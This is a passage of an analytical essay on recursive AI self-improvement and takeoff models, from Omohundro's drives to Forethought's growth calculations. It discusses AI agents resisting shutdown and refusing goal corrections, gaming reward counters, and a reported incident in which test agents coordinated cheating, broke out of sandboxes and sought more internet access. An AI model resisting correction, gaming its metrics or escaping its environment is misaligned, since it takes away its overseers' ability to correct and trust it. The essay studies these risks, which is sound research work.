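Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, turned these observations into a general argument about advanced AI of any design. By a "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, with no suggestion of an urge or a feeling. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the argument to a robot whose only goal is to win at chess:

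1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Some of these actions change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps in every later game, so self-improvement is among the most valuable things it can do.
3. A bad change would also affect every later game. The robot therefore studies itself before changing anything, and makes its goals explicit so that future versions will serve them.
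4. It protects those goals, because a version of itself that wanted something else would win fewer games.
5. It resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it wins no games while it is off.
6. It acquires energy, matter, space and time, which are useful for almost any goal, and has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

To make its goals explicit, the robot needs a way to weigh them against one another. Omohundro borrows the economists' idea of a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. He appeals to a theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected value of such a function, or it can lose resources for nothing. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and energy travelling in circles. Competitors in markets and in evolution exploit such inconsistencies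 only when they find them. A self-improving AI would look for all its own weaknesses in advance, and so would come to resemble the rational agent of economics.

Omohundro doubted that people could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. A robot with no access to its own code could build another machine to do the forbidden computations, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. He compared blocking such routes to a game of whack-a-mole. Even if the robot has a motive to get around a barrier, as he argued, its success also depends on how capable it is compared with whoever built the barrier, so a weak chess program with the same motive would fail.

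All the new goals in this argument are instrumental. The robot decides to rewrite its search algorithm, and perhaps to get more computers, in order to win at chess. It has moved up the ladder of goal setting to choosing its own research direction. Its final aim is still the one its builders wrote, and the fourth step gives the robot a reason to keep that aim.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states this as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so becoming smarter would not by itself give the chess robot a worthier goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would still pursue similar intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves, improving their thinking and acquiring more resources.

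Together the theses mean that the control claim depends less on an AI inventing its own purpose. If people specify the final aim badly, a capable agent could cause great harm through the subgoals it chose to pursue that aim. It would also have a reason to stop people from correcting the mistake. This is why Yudkowsky had put goal preservation among the subgoals to avoid. An AI that takes its goals to be correct by definition has a motive to resist correction, so he wanted an AI to treat the description of its goals as possibly wrong or incomplete. A correction from the programmers would then help it find out what its goals should be.

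### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built goal preservation into a formal design, the Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003. One part of the machine acts in the world, and another searches for mathematical proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, all of its code and its utility function. The utility function is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

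The proof searcher considers possible rewrites of the machine's code, including the proof searcher itself. It carries out a rewrite only after it has proved a statement of this form:

expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might gain by waiting, including better rewrites it might find later. A proof therefore establishes both that the new code is better than the old and that the machine should not wait for something better still. Schmidhuber called such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. As Zhang and colleagues note, this one theorem covers every level of self-improvement, because a change to the code that makes improvements has to pass the same test as any other change.

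The Gödel machine's utility function is part of its code, so the machine could rewrite it, but it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its current utility function. Its current goals govern all its other changes too. The machine still satisfies Yudkowsky's demanding definition of recursive self-improvement, because no level of it is protected from change.

Because of this safeguard, the machine rejects the many good changes that have no proof. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Trusting a successor that works by proof is also a problem. To approve it in advance, an agent would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent would have to prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent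 system cannot do this in general. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, along with some partial ways around it.

Builders of practical systems no longer require a proof that each change serves the machine's goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for example, tests its changes on benchmarks instead. This makes it possible to build, but a benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof.

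Even a proof that a rewrite is an improvement shows only that it better serves the goal as written. Omohundro's chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function is the size of that count, the best rewrite is one that lets the robot raise the count without playing, which is close to what EURISKO's heuristic H59 did with its credits. Faking the count would gain the robot nothing if its utility function referred to actual games instead.

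### An agent that gets an offer to change its goal

Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it calculates the value of replacing it. Suppose the company's agent has ten days left to work, and its goal is to write correct programs. It writes ten a day. Someone offers to replace this goal with writing as many lines of code as possible. With the new goal, the agent would write 1,000 lines a day, most of them useless, and complete only two correct programs a day.

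*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent that would treat the offer differently. The numbers below come from applying the paper's definitions to this example.

| Agent | How it calculates | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 10,000 | Accepts |
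| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming its behaviour will not change | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current goal, predicting how it will behave afterwards | 100 | 20 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent would do even better with a goal that is fully satisfied whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that it will choose such a goal if it can, after which it has no reason to do anything useful. The ignorant agent has no wish to change its goal but fails to see the harm in doing so. If the offer included a free finished program, accepting would be worth 101, so it would accept.

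Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro's fourth step requires. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. On this result, Omohundro's claim about nearly all advanced AI applies only to agents designed this way.

"Harmless" here means only that the agent keeps pursuing the goal it had. Suppose the engineers realise their mistake and offer the agent a better goal, which is to write correct programs that people can also read. The agent would write eight of these a day. Judged by its current goal, accepting the change is worth 80 and refusing it is worth 100, so the realistic agent turns down a correction that everyone at the company wants. If it could stop the engineers from making the correction anyway, it would have a reason to do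 so.

The theorem also assumes an agent that reasons perfectly. A real agent could try to keep its goal and still lose it by misjudging the effect of an edit to itself, as in Yudkowsky's account of drift.

Omohundro mentions three further exceptions, which arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent might have an odd goal about its own utility function, such as keeping the function's value at zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space if it never expects to need them. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. A threatened agent might give itself a real desire for revenge and let others see it. Suppose a rival is about to destroy 50 of the agent's programs, and a visible desire for revenge would deter the rival but bring an expected loss equivalent to five programs. By its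 original goal, the agent gains 45 programs by adopting a second one. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the world responds to an agent's actions, not its goals.

The case matters because an agent that started with one final goal ends up with two. Nobody gave it the second, which it adopted to help achieve the first.

### Chalmers and the motive to continue

Good's argument moved from what a machine could do to what would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers made the gap between these explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

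1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.

Chalmers concluded that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI++ (his term for superintelligence) before too long. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought that years would not be unreasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

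A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that a system with the capacity to do something will do it if it has enough motivation and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater can therefore be situational, such as a nuclear war, or motivational, when people or the machines lack sufficient desire to take the next step.

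Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops systems from using their capacity, so the phrase "absent defeaters" does not protect the argument from every counterexample. If AI+ systems try as hard as they can and each improvement is still smaller than the last, no defeater is present and premise 3 is false. To support that premise, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good left out this kind of assumption about returns.

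Omohundro's drives are a reply to one kind of motivational defeater, indifference to self-improvement. If almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself, such indifference should be rare among advanced AIs. Chalmers allows that it might not be rare. People might design AI+ systems to be unwilling to create successors, or the systems might be unwilling because they understand that doing so is against their interests.

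### Would an AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor, develops the second possibility in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that people have reason to fear more capable AI because it might have different goals and be able to overpower them. By the same reasoning, an AI should fear a more capable successor, so an AI with goals to protect would hold back from improving itself.

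Salib's argument sets two of Omohundro's drives against each other. The drive to improve favours building the successor, and the drive to protect one's goals favours caution. The company's realistic agent can be used to compare them. It expects to write 100 correct programs by continuing as it is. A successor would write 200 if it shared the agent's goal and 20 if it did not. If *p* is the chance that the goal fails to carry over, building the successor is worthwhile when

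200(1 − p) + 20p > 100,

which holds for any *p* below about 56%. An agent that cares about nothing but its current goal would accept an even chance of losing it, because the possible gain is so large. Goal preservation therefore does not guarantee that goals stay the same from one generation to the next.

Salib considers a worse outcome, in which the successor works against its maker. If a successor with the wrong goal would do damage equal to losing 1,000 programs, the agent should go ahead only when *p* is below about 8%. That decision depends on how well the agent can align its successor, meaning how reliably it can pass on its own goals. Salib therefore emphasises the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, recognise the danger in doing so, and align the result. If they recognise the danger before they can align their successors, they have reason to wait.

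There are good replies to this, though none fully removes the problem. Many improvements don't involve creating a new mind. Faster chips, a larger memory or a better proof-checking tool could make an agent more capable with little risk to its goals, and an agent wary of successors could take these first. Competition can also raise the risk an agent should accept. If the engineers will retire the agent in three days whatever it does, refusing is worth only 30 programs, and the acceptable risk rises from 8% to about 14%. People at AI companies recognise the danger of building something smarter than themselves and continue partly because others will build it if they don't, and an AI with rivals could reason the same way.

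In the company's loop, the agent doesn't need to want a successor, because the engineers have told it to build one. Salib argues that valuing its own goals would slow down an AI acting alone. In a supervised loop, the same motive could make the process less trustworthy. An agent that obeyed instructions but valued its own goals might do the work badly, or try to give the next model those goals instead of the ones the engineers intended.

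### Bostrom's equation and the crossover point

Motive alone says nothing about speed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. This skilled effort may come from the project building the system, the rest of the world or the system itself. Bostrom calls the point at which the system becomes the main source the "crossover".

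A small model shows what the crossover changes. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, in arbitrary units, and suppose that people always contribute 10 units of effort while the system contributes *I* units. With a constant recalcitrance of 10,

dI/dt = (10 + I) ÷ 10 per year.

If people did all the work, the system would gain one unit a year and take 99 years to go from 1 to 100. With its own help, it reaches the crossover, *I* = 10, after six years and 100 after 23 years. From then on its intelligence doubles roughly every seven years, which is exponential growth but too slow to call an explosion.

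Growth after the crossover depends mainly on recalcitrance. The following three cases all have a recalcitrance of 10 at the crossover, so growth is equally fast at that moment.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time from I = 10 to I = 100 |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | 73 years |
| Stays constant | 17 years |
| Falls in proportion as I rises | 6 years, and infinite within 7 |

Real systems can't become infinite, so the last case has to break down at some physical limit. The units are also arbitrary. If one unit of time were a month instead of a year, even the slowest case would take only about six years.

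Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce a soft takeoff between the two. The Alignment Forum entry gives three of his reasons for expecting it to blow up. One improvement often leads to another, there may be spare hardware that better software could use at once, and a search sometimes finds a run of easy problems. The equation only partly supports his argument. Steady exponential growth does require a precise balance, but when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles at about one unit a year, which is neither flat nor explosive. Hanson, who disagreed with him in 2008, expected improvements to accumulate gradually.

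Bostrom defines the crossover by who does the work, so a system could be past it, contributing nearly all of the optimization power, while people still choose what it tries to improve and decide which changes count. Motivation also affects when the crossover comes. The model above assumes that the system puts all of its ability into self-improvement. If it put in only a tenth, because its goals or its owners directed the rest elsewhere, the crossover would come at *I* = 100 instead of 10. A complete motivational defeater would reduce its contribution to zero, and progress would depend on human effort alone.

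### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. He argues that the hypothesis requires scientifically implausible growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence to overcome the case for scepticism.

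In Bostrom's terms, Thorstad's main reason is that recalcitrance tends to rise. Researchers find the easier ideas first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades because research effort grew so much. Economists found that each doubling eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. More computing power can also bring disappointing returns. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computation for roughly steady gains in playing strength. And the slowest part of a process may limit its overall speed, however fast the other parts become.

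These points are strong evidence against the proportionality thesis as a general law. AM and EURISKO fit the same pattern, because each useful concept was harder to reach than the last. But the doublings in the chip example continued for decades, although each one was harder, because the number of researchers kept rising. A self-improving AI would add to the research effort as it improved, and could run many copies of itself. Rising recalcitrance rules out an explosion only if it outpaces this growth in effort, and the chip figures come from a period when people supplied almost all of the research effort. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses further limits that come from computation itself. Such limits would eventually stop the process, but they matter little for takeoff if they lie far above the human level.

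Thorstad's objection does not weaken Omohundro's argument about drives, because an agent could have every reason to improve itself and still make slow progress. Slow progress could even give it more reason to acquire resources, since buying or taking more computers may be easier than finding a better algorithm.

### Do trained models have goals of this kind?

Omohundro, Schmidhuber and Everitt all describe agents with a utility function, but nobody writes one for a language model. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs score well, and no line of code specifies what the model is trying to achieve. The same model may also appear to pursue quite different goals under different prompts. It is therefore not obvious what such a system would protect if it tried to protect its goals.

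The theorem that Omohundro uses doesn't close this gap, because it concerns agents that behave *as if* they maximised a utility function, and almost any behaviour qualifies if the function is strange enough. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that even a robot that only twitches can count as a perfect maximiser of a function that rewards exactly those twitches. Such a robot has no use for money or faster chips. The argument for drives must also assume that the agent cares about outcomes in the world and makes plans to bring them about. Eric Drexler proposed using many AI services, each doing a limited task, to gain the benefits of advanced AI without such an agent.

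However, an agent could show some of these drives without being an ideal maximiser. It would only need to work on a task over many steps, as models in a harness already do, and notice that more access or computing power would help.

An incident during OpenAI's tests of AI agents on hacking tasks provides some evidence. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated it in August 2026. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck by how much of this was opportunistic. For instance, the agents worked hard to get better internet access, which they often described as a general capability that might be useful to the group.

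This resembles the last of Omohundro's steps more than the fifth. Some agents gave up their own environments so that others could receive information, which is hard to explain as a drive for self-protection. It fits Yudkowsky's 2001 version better, in which an agent wants some capable system with its goals to exist but has no special attachment to itself. The agents came up with the message board and the search for better access themselves, in pursuit of tasks that people had set. They did not improve their own models or choose a new final aim.

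## 2019 to 2026: Takeoff models and the human choice of goals

The arguments about drives concern a single agent that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described an intelligence explosion without such an agent. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and laying out chips. None requires a system that can do everything, so companies can automate them one at a time with specialised tools. Because these tools are themselves AI software, improving them speeds up the development of better ones. Drexler thought this process was already under way and saw no obvious limit to how fast it could go.

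He calls the tools "services". A translation service, for example, might be superhuman at translating and draw on broad knowledge of the world, but its task ends with the translation, and acquiring more computers would hinder that task. Another service could develop new services when people ask for them, so improvement in this picture is recursive even though no single system improves itself.

Drexler gives two reasons to expect this route before a self-transforming agent. First, combining all of AI research in one agent does not simplify the research and makes the parts harder to test. Second, an AI that could improve itself until it was dangerous would first have to be good at building AI, and developers who had such a system would naturally use it for their ordinary research.

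He concedes that his automated research process can devise new training data and even new performance metrics, which reaches the criterion level of the ladder. People move toward describing tasks in general terms and judging the results. He also grants that curiosity will lead people to build self-directed agents, and that good AI services would make such agents easier to build. But he denies that research needs self-directed agents, and thinks a final aim of its own would not make a system more useful in the loop.

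Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Drexler was partly right about AI companies in 2026, where people still set the aims of the research. However, one general-purpose model now does many of the tasks he assigned to specialised tools. Bounded tasks have also turned out to be a weaker constraint than he expected, since the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments had bounded tasks too.

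Drexler also argues that human goal setting need not slow the loop. He distinguishes three human roles: participating in the research loop, which can delay it; guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results; and monitoring it for danger. People can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so in his view they could keep doing both without slowing it.

That works only if research can continue while people decide. If the company's agent has to wait for the engineers to choose its next project, their guidance delays it just as their participation would. The delay from human direction-setting depends on how often the loop needs a new direction and how fast everything else runs, and growth models can quantify both.

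### When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published one of the early formal models of takeoff in 2023. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. The model behind their argument treats software as a single quantity, S, which doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or makes some other improvement that is equally useful. Its growth rate depends on research effort, R:

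growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and some steps must wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

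While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the number of researchers is the number of copies the chips can run, which is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find is an argument that β is positive. The model already includes a positive β, and whether there is an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β.

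The table compares three values of r. In each case λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months, roughly the recent pace according to Forethought.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 22 months | 30 months | 50 months |
| Time for twenty doublings | 34 months | 5 years | 16 years |

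With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 45 months. Real software must have some limit, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lets r fall to zero as software approaches a ceiling. Its guess for the ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

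Automating research would also speed it up immediately. Forethought considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but crowding and a fixed supply of chips reduce its effect to a speed-up of about 15 in a simple calculation. Forethought uses 8 as its central estimate. At that speed, the company's software would become about a thousand times better (ten doublings) in about six months even with r at 0.8, which does not meet the condition for an explosion.

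### How large r is

To estimate r, researchers count how many times software has doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The best data, on image-recognition models, give a figure of about 1.4. Forethought adjusts this figure in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
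| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The smallest of these steps changes r by 0.5, more than twice the distance between the final figure and the threshold of 1. Forethought therefore uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimates about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. It also estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

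Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reaches the opposite conclusion by giving chips a larger role. If chips account for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, an explosion driven by labour alone gets only a third of the measured returns, which puts r below 1.

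In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend the condition to research that AI has only partly taken over. For each route by which better software affects the next improvement, they measure how much a 1% gain in software changes the rate of improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if these effects add up to more than 1. Davidson's model has two routes, with effects of 1 − β and λ, so the condition is again that λ is larger than β.

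Cunningham and colleagues then compare this condition with data. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been roughly 9%. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times required. The gain per point has been rising lately, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. One reason they give for why it could stay low is that agents may help with some parts of research but not others, for example because they lack taste.

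### What happens if people keep a fixed share of the work

Forethought assumes in its forecasts that people impose no further delays once AI can do the research, not even to understand what the AI has found or to check that it is safe. This assumption fails if people keep setting the direction of the research.

Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, of which people spend 5 choosing a direction. If AI makes the other 95 days of work ten times as fast, the round takes 14.5 days and research is 6.9 times as fast. In general, if direction-setting is a fraction h of the work and the rest runs s times faster,

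speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h at 5%, an s of 100 gives a speed-up of 16.8. Even infinitely fast machines could not raise the speed-up above 20, because the 5 days would remain.

If the AI also took over direction-setting, and did it s times faster than people, research as a whole would become s times faster. This last step multiplies research speed by 1 + h(s − 1). At a 5% share, that factor is 1.05 when the AI is twice as fast as people, 1.45 when it is ten times as fast, and almost 6 when it is a hundred times as fast.

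In a software intelligence explosion, s would keep rising as the software improved. The next table adds the human share to the growth model, assuming that the machines' part of the work speeds up in proportion to S. It shows the growth rate of software relative to its starting rate.

| Level of software | r = 1.2, AI does everything | r = 1.2, people keep 5% | r = 0.8, AI does everything | r = 0.8, people keep 5% |
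|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

With r at 1.2, a fixed human share of 5% turns an explosion into a slowdown, because research effort can never exceed 20 times its starting level while improvements keep getting harder to find. This is a much stronger version of the speed claim than a delay of a few days per round would suggest.

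But this depends on the human share staying fixed, and there are several ways to shrink it. People could choose the next direction while the machines are still working on the last one. At s = 10 the machines need 9.5 days and people need 5, so the machines would not have to wait for people. Drexler had this case in mind. At s = 100 the machines finish in less than a day and do have to wait.

People could also set a direction less often. Doing so once every ten rounds would raise the ceiling from 20 to 200. But the agent would then make the other nine choices itself, so people would keep up with the machines only by setting broader goals and leaving more of the research direction to them.

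Better technology may also reduce the number of tasks that only people can do. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share of research tasks by μ%. Under the simple formula above, once the machines are very fast, research effort then grows like S^μ (for μ below 1), so growth keeps accelerating only if r × μ is above 1. With r at 1.2, μ has to be above 0.83, so the human share must shrink almost as fast as the software improves. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

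### Research taste

These calculations treat every direction as equally good, but the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, does not. It distinguishes a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the best people but lags behind in research taste, from a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers. According to Forethought, the Project forecast that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher 417 times as fast. Neither system existed at the time, and the two differ in more than taste. In this forecast, though, most of the speed-up comes only when AI is good at research as a whole.

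To see how taste and speed trade off, suppose that one direction in four succeeds when people choose, but only one in ten when the agent does. People still need 5 days to choose a direction.

When machines are ten times as fast as people, letting people choose the goals produces 1.7 successes every 100 days, and letting the agent choose produces 1. When machines are a hundred times as fast, the figures are 4.2 and 10. The two are equal when 1 + h(s − 1) is 2.5, which happens when the machines are 31 times as fast. The agent's poorer choices always reduce successes by a factor of 2.5, but the delay from waiting for people matters more as the machines get faster. A company that cared only about speed would therefore eventually let the agent choose, even if the agent never chose as well as its engineers.

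The example assumes that a bad direction wastes only one round and that someone can tell afterwards whether it paid off. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives reason to doubt the second assumption, since they find that self-improvement works best where a formal verifier checks the results and worst where a system assesses itself. An agent that can't recognise a bad direction won't drop it after one round. They also mention "scientific amnesia", in which systems get better results from one research campaign to the next without learning how to do research. An agent with this problem would not develop better research taste, even as its results improved.

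Taste also affects which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, in which AI gets much better at AI research benchmarks but not at most economically valuable tasks. An agent that chose directions by their benchmark scores could cause this without reducing measured speed.

### Whether chips limit the number of experiments

The agent in the example makes up for its poor taste by running many more experiments, most of which fail. Those experiments need chips, and the number of chips stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

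The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips and research labour start with equal weight, and a company increases its research labour a hundredfold without buying more chips. If the elasticity is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 35 times. With an elasticity of 1, the value Forethought assumes, it rises 10 times. With an elasticity of 0.5 it can't double, and with an elasticity of 0 it doesn't rise at all. The human-share formula is the same equation with an elasticity of 0.5, so the earlier calculation treated people and machines as poor substitutes for each other.

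Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They tracked the ratio of research computing to staff from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted heavily toward computing, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 and suggests that computing and staff can easily replace each other.

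But as models grew, researchers needed to run larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

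The two results imply different conditions for an explosion. If labour can replace chips, r must be above 1, as before. If it can't, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. If β were negative, a fixed staff of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is secure, and both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. To estimate spending on research computing, Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the result, which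 should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases and might learn to do it better. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a more direct test: giving research teams randomised computing budgets and measuring how much their progress suffers.

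If chips limit the number of experiments, a company gains nothing by choosing experiments faster once all its chips are busy, but it still gets the full benefit of choosing better ones. Raising the success rate from one in ten to one in four would make research 2.5 times as productive with the same chips. Under that limit, letting the agent in the example set the direction of research would be a mistake, however fast it was.

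### A threshold that does not depend on speed

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper by Mikhail Burtsev, separates how fast a loop runs from whether its gains build on one another. It gives the condition for self-amplification as

χ × a ÷ σ > 1

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing stood in the way. Only a fraction χ (chi) of this gain survives review, testing and training to reach the next system. The last term, σ (sigma), is the rate at which progress gets harder. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, a starts at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2, so each gain is only 0.75 times the size of the one before, and the gains fade out. If the company raised χ to 0.8, the multiplier would be 1.2 and the gains would grow each cycle. This multiplier plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k.

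The condition does not depend on speed. More money or more researchers make progress faster, but in the basic model they don't change whether it amplifies itself. Neither does τ, the delay before a gain returns as faster research, which only determines how quickly amplification shows. For example, if the number is 1.5 and research is fast compared with the delay, a gain doubles in about ten months when the delay is six months, and in about five when it is three. If the number is below 1, the gain fades however short the delay is.

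Human direction-setting can affect more than one parameter of this model. If people only add a few days to each cycle, they lengthen τ, and removing them from the choice would speed up an explosion without causing one. If they can't keep up with what the AI produces, good results go unused and χ falls. Burtsev notes that human review may become such a limit as the volume of research grows. How well people choose directions affects a, because a badly chosen improvement adds little to later research.

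Burtsev's scenarios also show that feedback from AI to AI research can speed up progress even below the threshold where it becomes self-amplifying. In his model, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback that stays below the threshold, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. He chose the inputs for illustration, so only the comparison between the scenarios is meaningful.

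In all of them the amplification eventually ends because ideas within one approach to AI run out, though a new approach can restart it. Finding that new approach is a second role for direction-setting, and doing existing research faster may not help with it. Drexler expected fundamental innovations and the definition of new "search spaces" (the ranges of designs that automated tools explore) to depend on human insight for some time. If he was right, an AI that took over only the routine choices would use up each approach sooner and then have to wait for people to come up with another.

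### When handing over direction-setting changes the forecast

At present, letting AI choose the direction of research would hardly change a forecast based on speed. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that work took no time at all and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Handing over another 5% of the work, whether choosing the direction or almost any other task, would raise this to 1.45.

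Whether people or machines choose the direction becomes important when machines do nearly everything else at tens or hundreds of times human speed, and the effect depends on r. If r is a little above 1, this choice can determine whether progress accelerates or slows down, as the table of growth rates shows. If r is 0.8, progress slows down either way, but at a software level of 1,000 it is still about ten times as fast if people have handed over their 5% as it is if they have kept it. Forecasts that leave out the human share are therefore least reliable around r = 1, where Forethought's central estimate lies.

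If experiments are the bottleneck, the forecast depends on whether AI chooses experiments better than people do, and researchers have only begun to test this. Handing the choice to AI would slow research down if AI still chose worse than people, and speed it up once AI chose better, even if AI took as long over each decision as people do.

All of these models concern the research direction. Some also allow for better or worse judgement in choosing it, but none includes a speedup from AI having a final aim of its own. A different aim could slow the loop down if the AI spent part of its effort on something other than research. On this point the growth models support Drexler. Competition for speed gives a company a reason to let AI choose what to work on, but not the final aim of that work.

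## 2025 and 2026: Language models that write their own tasks and rewrite their own code

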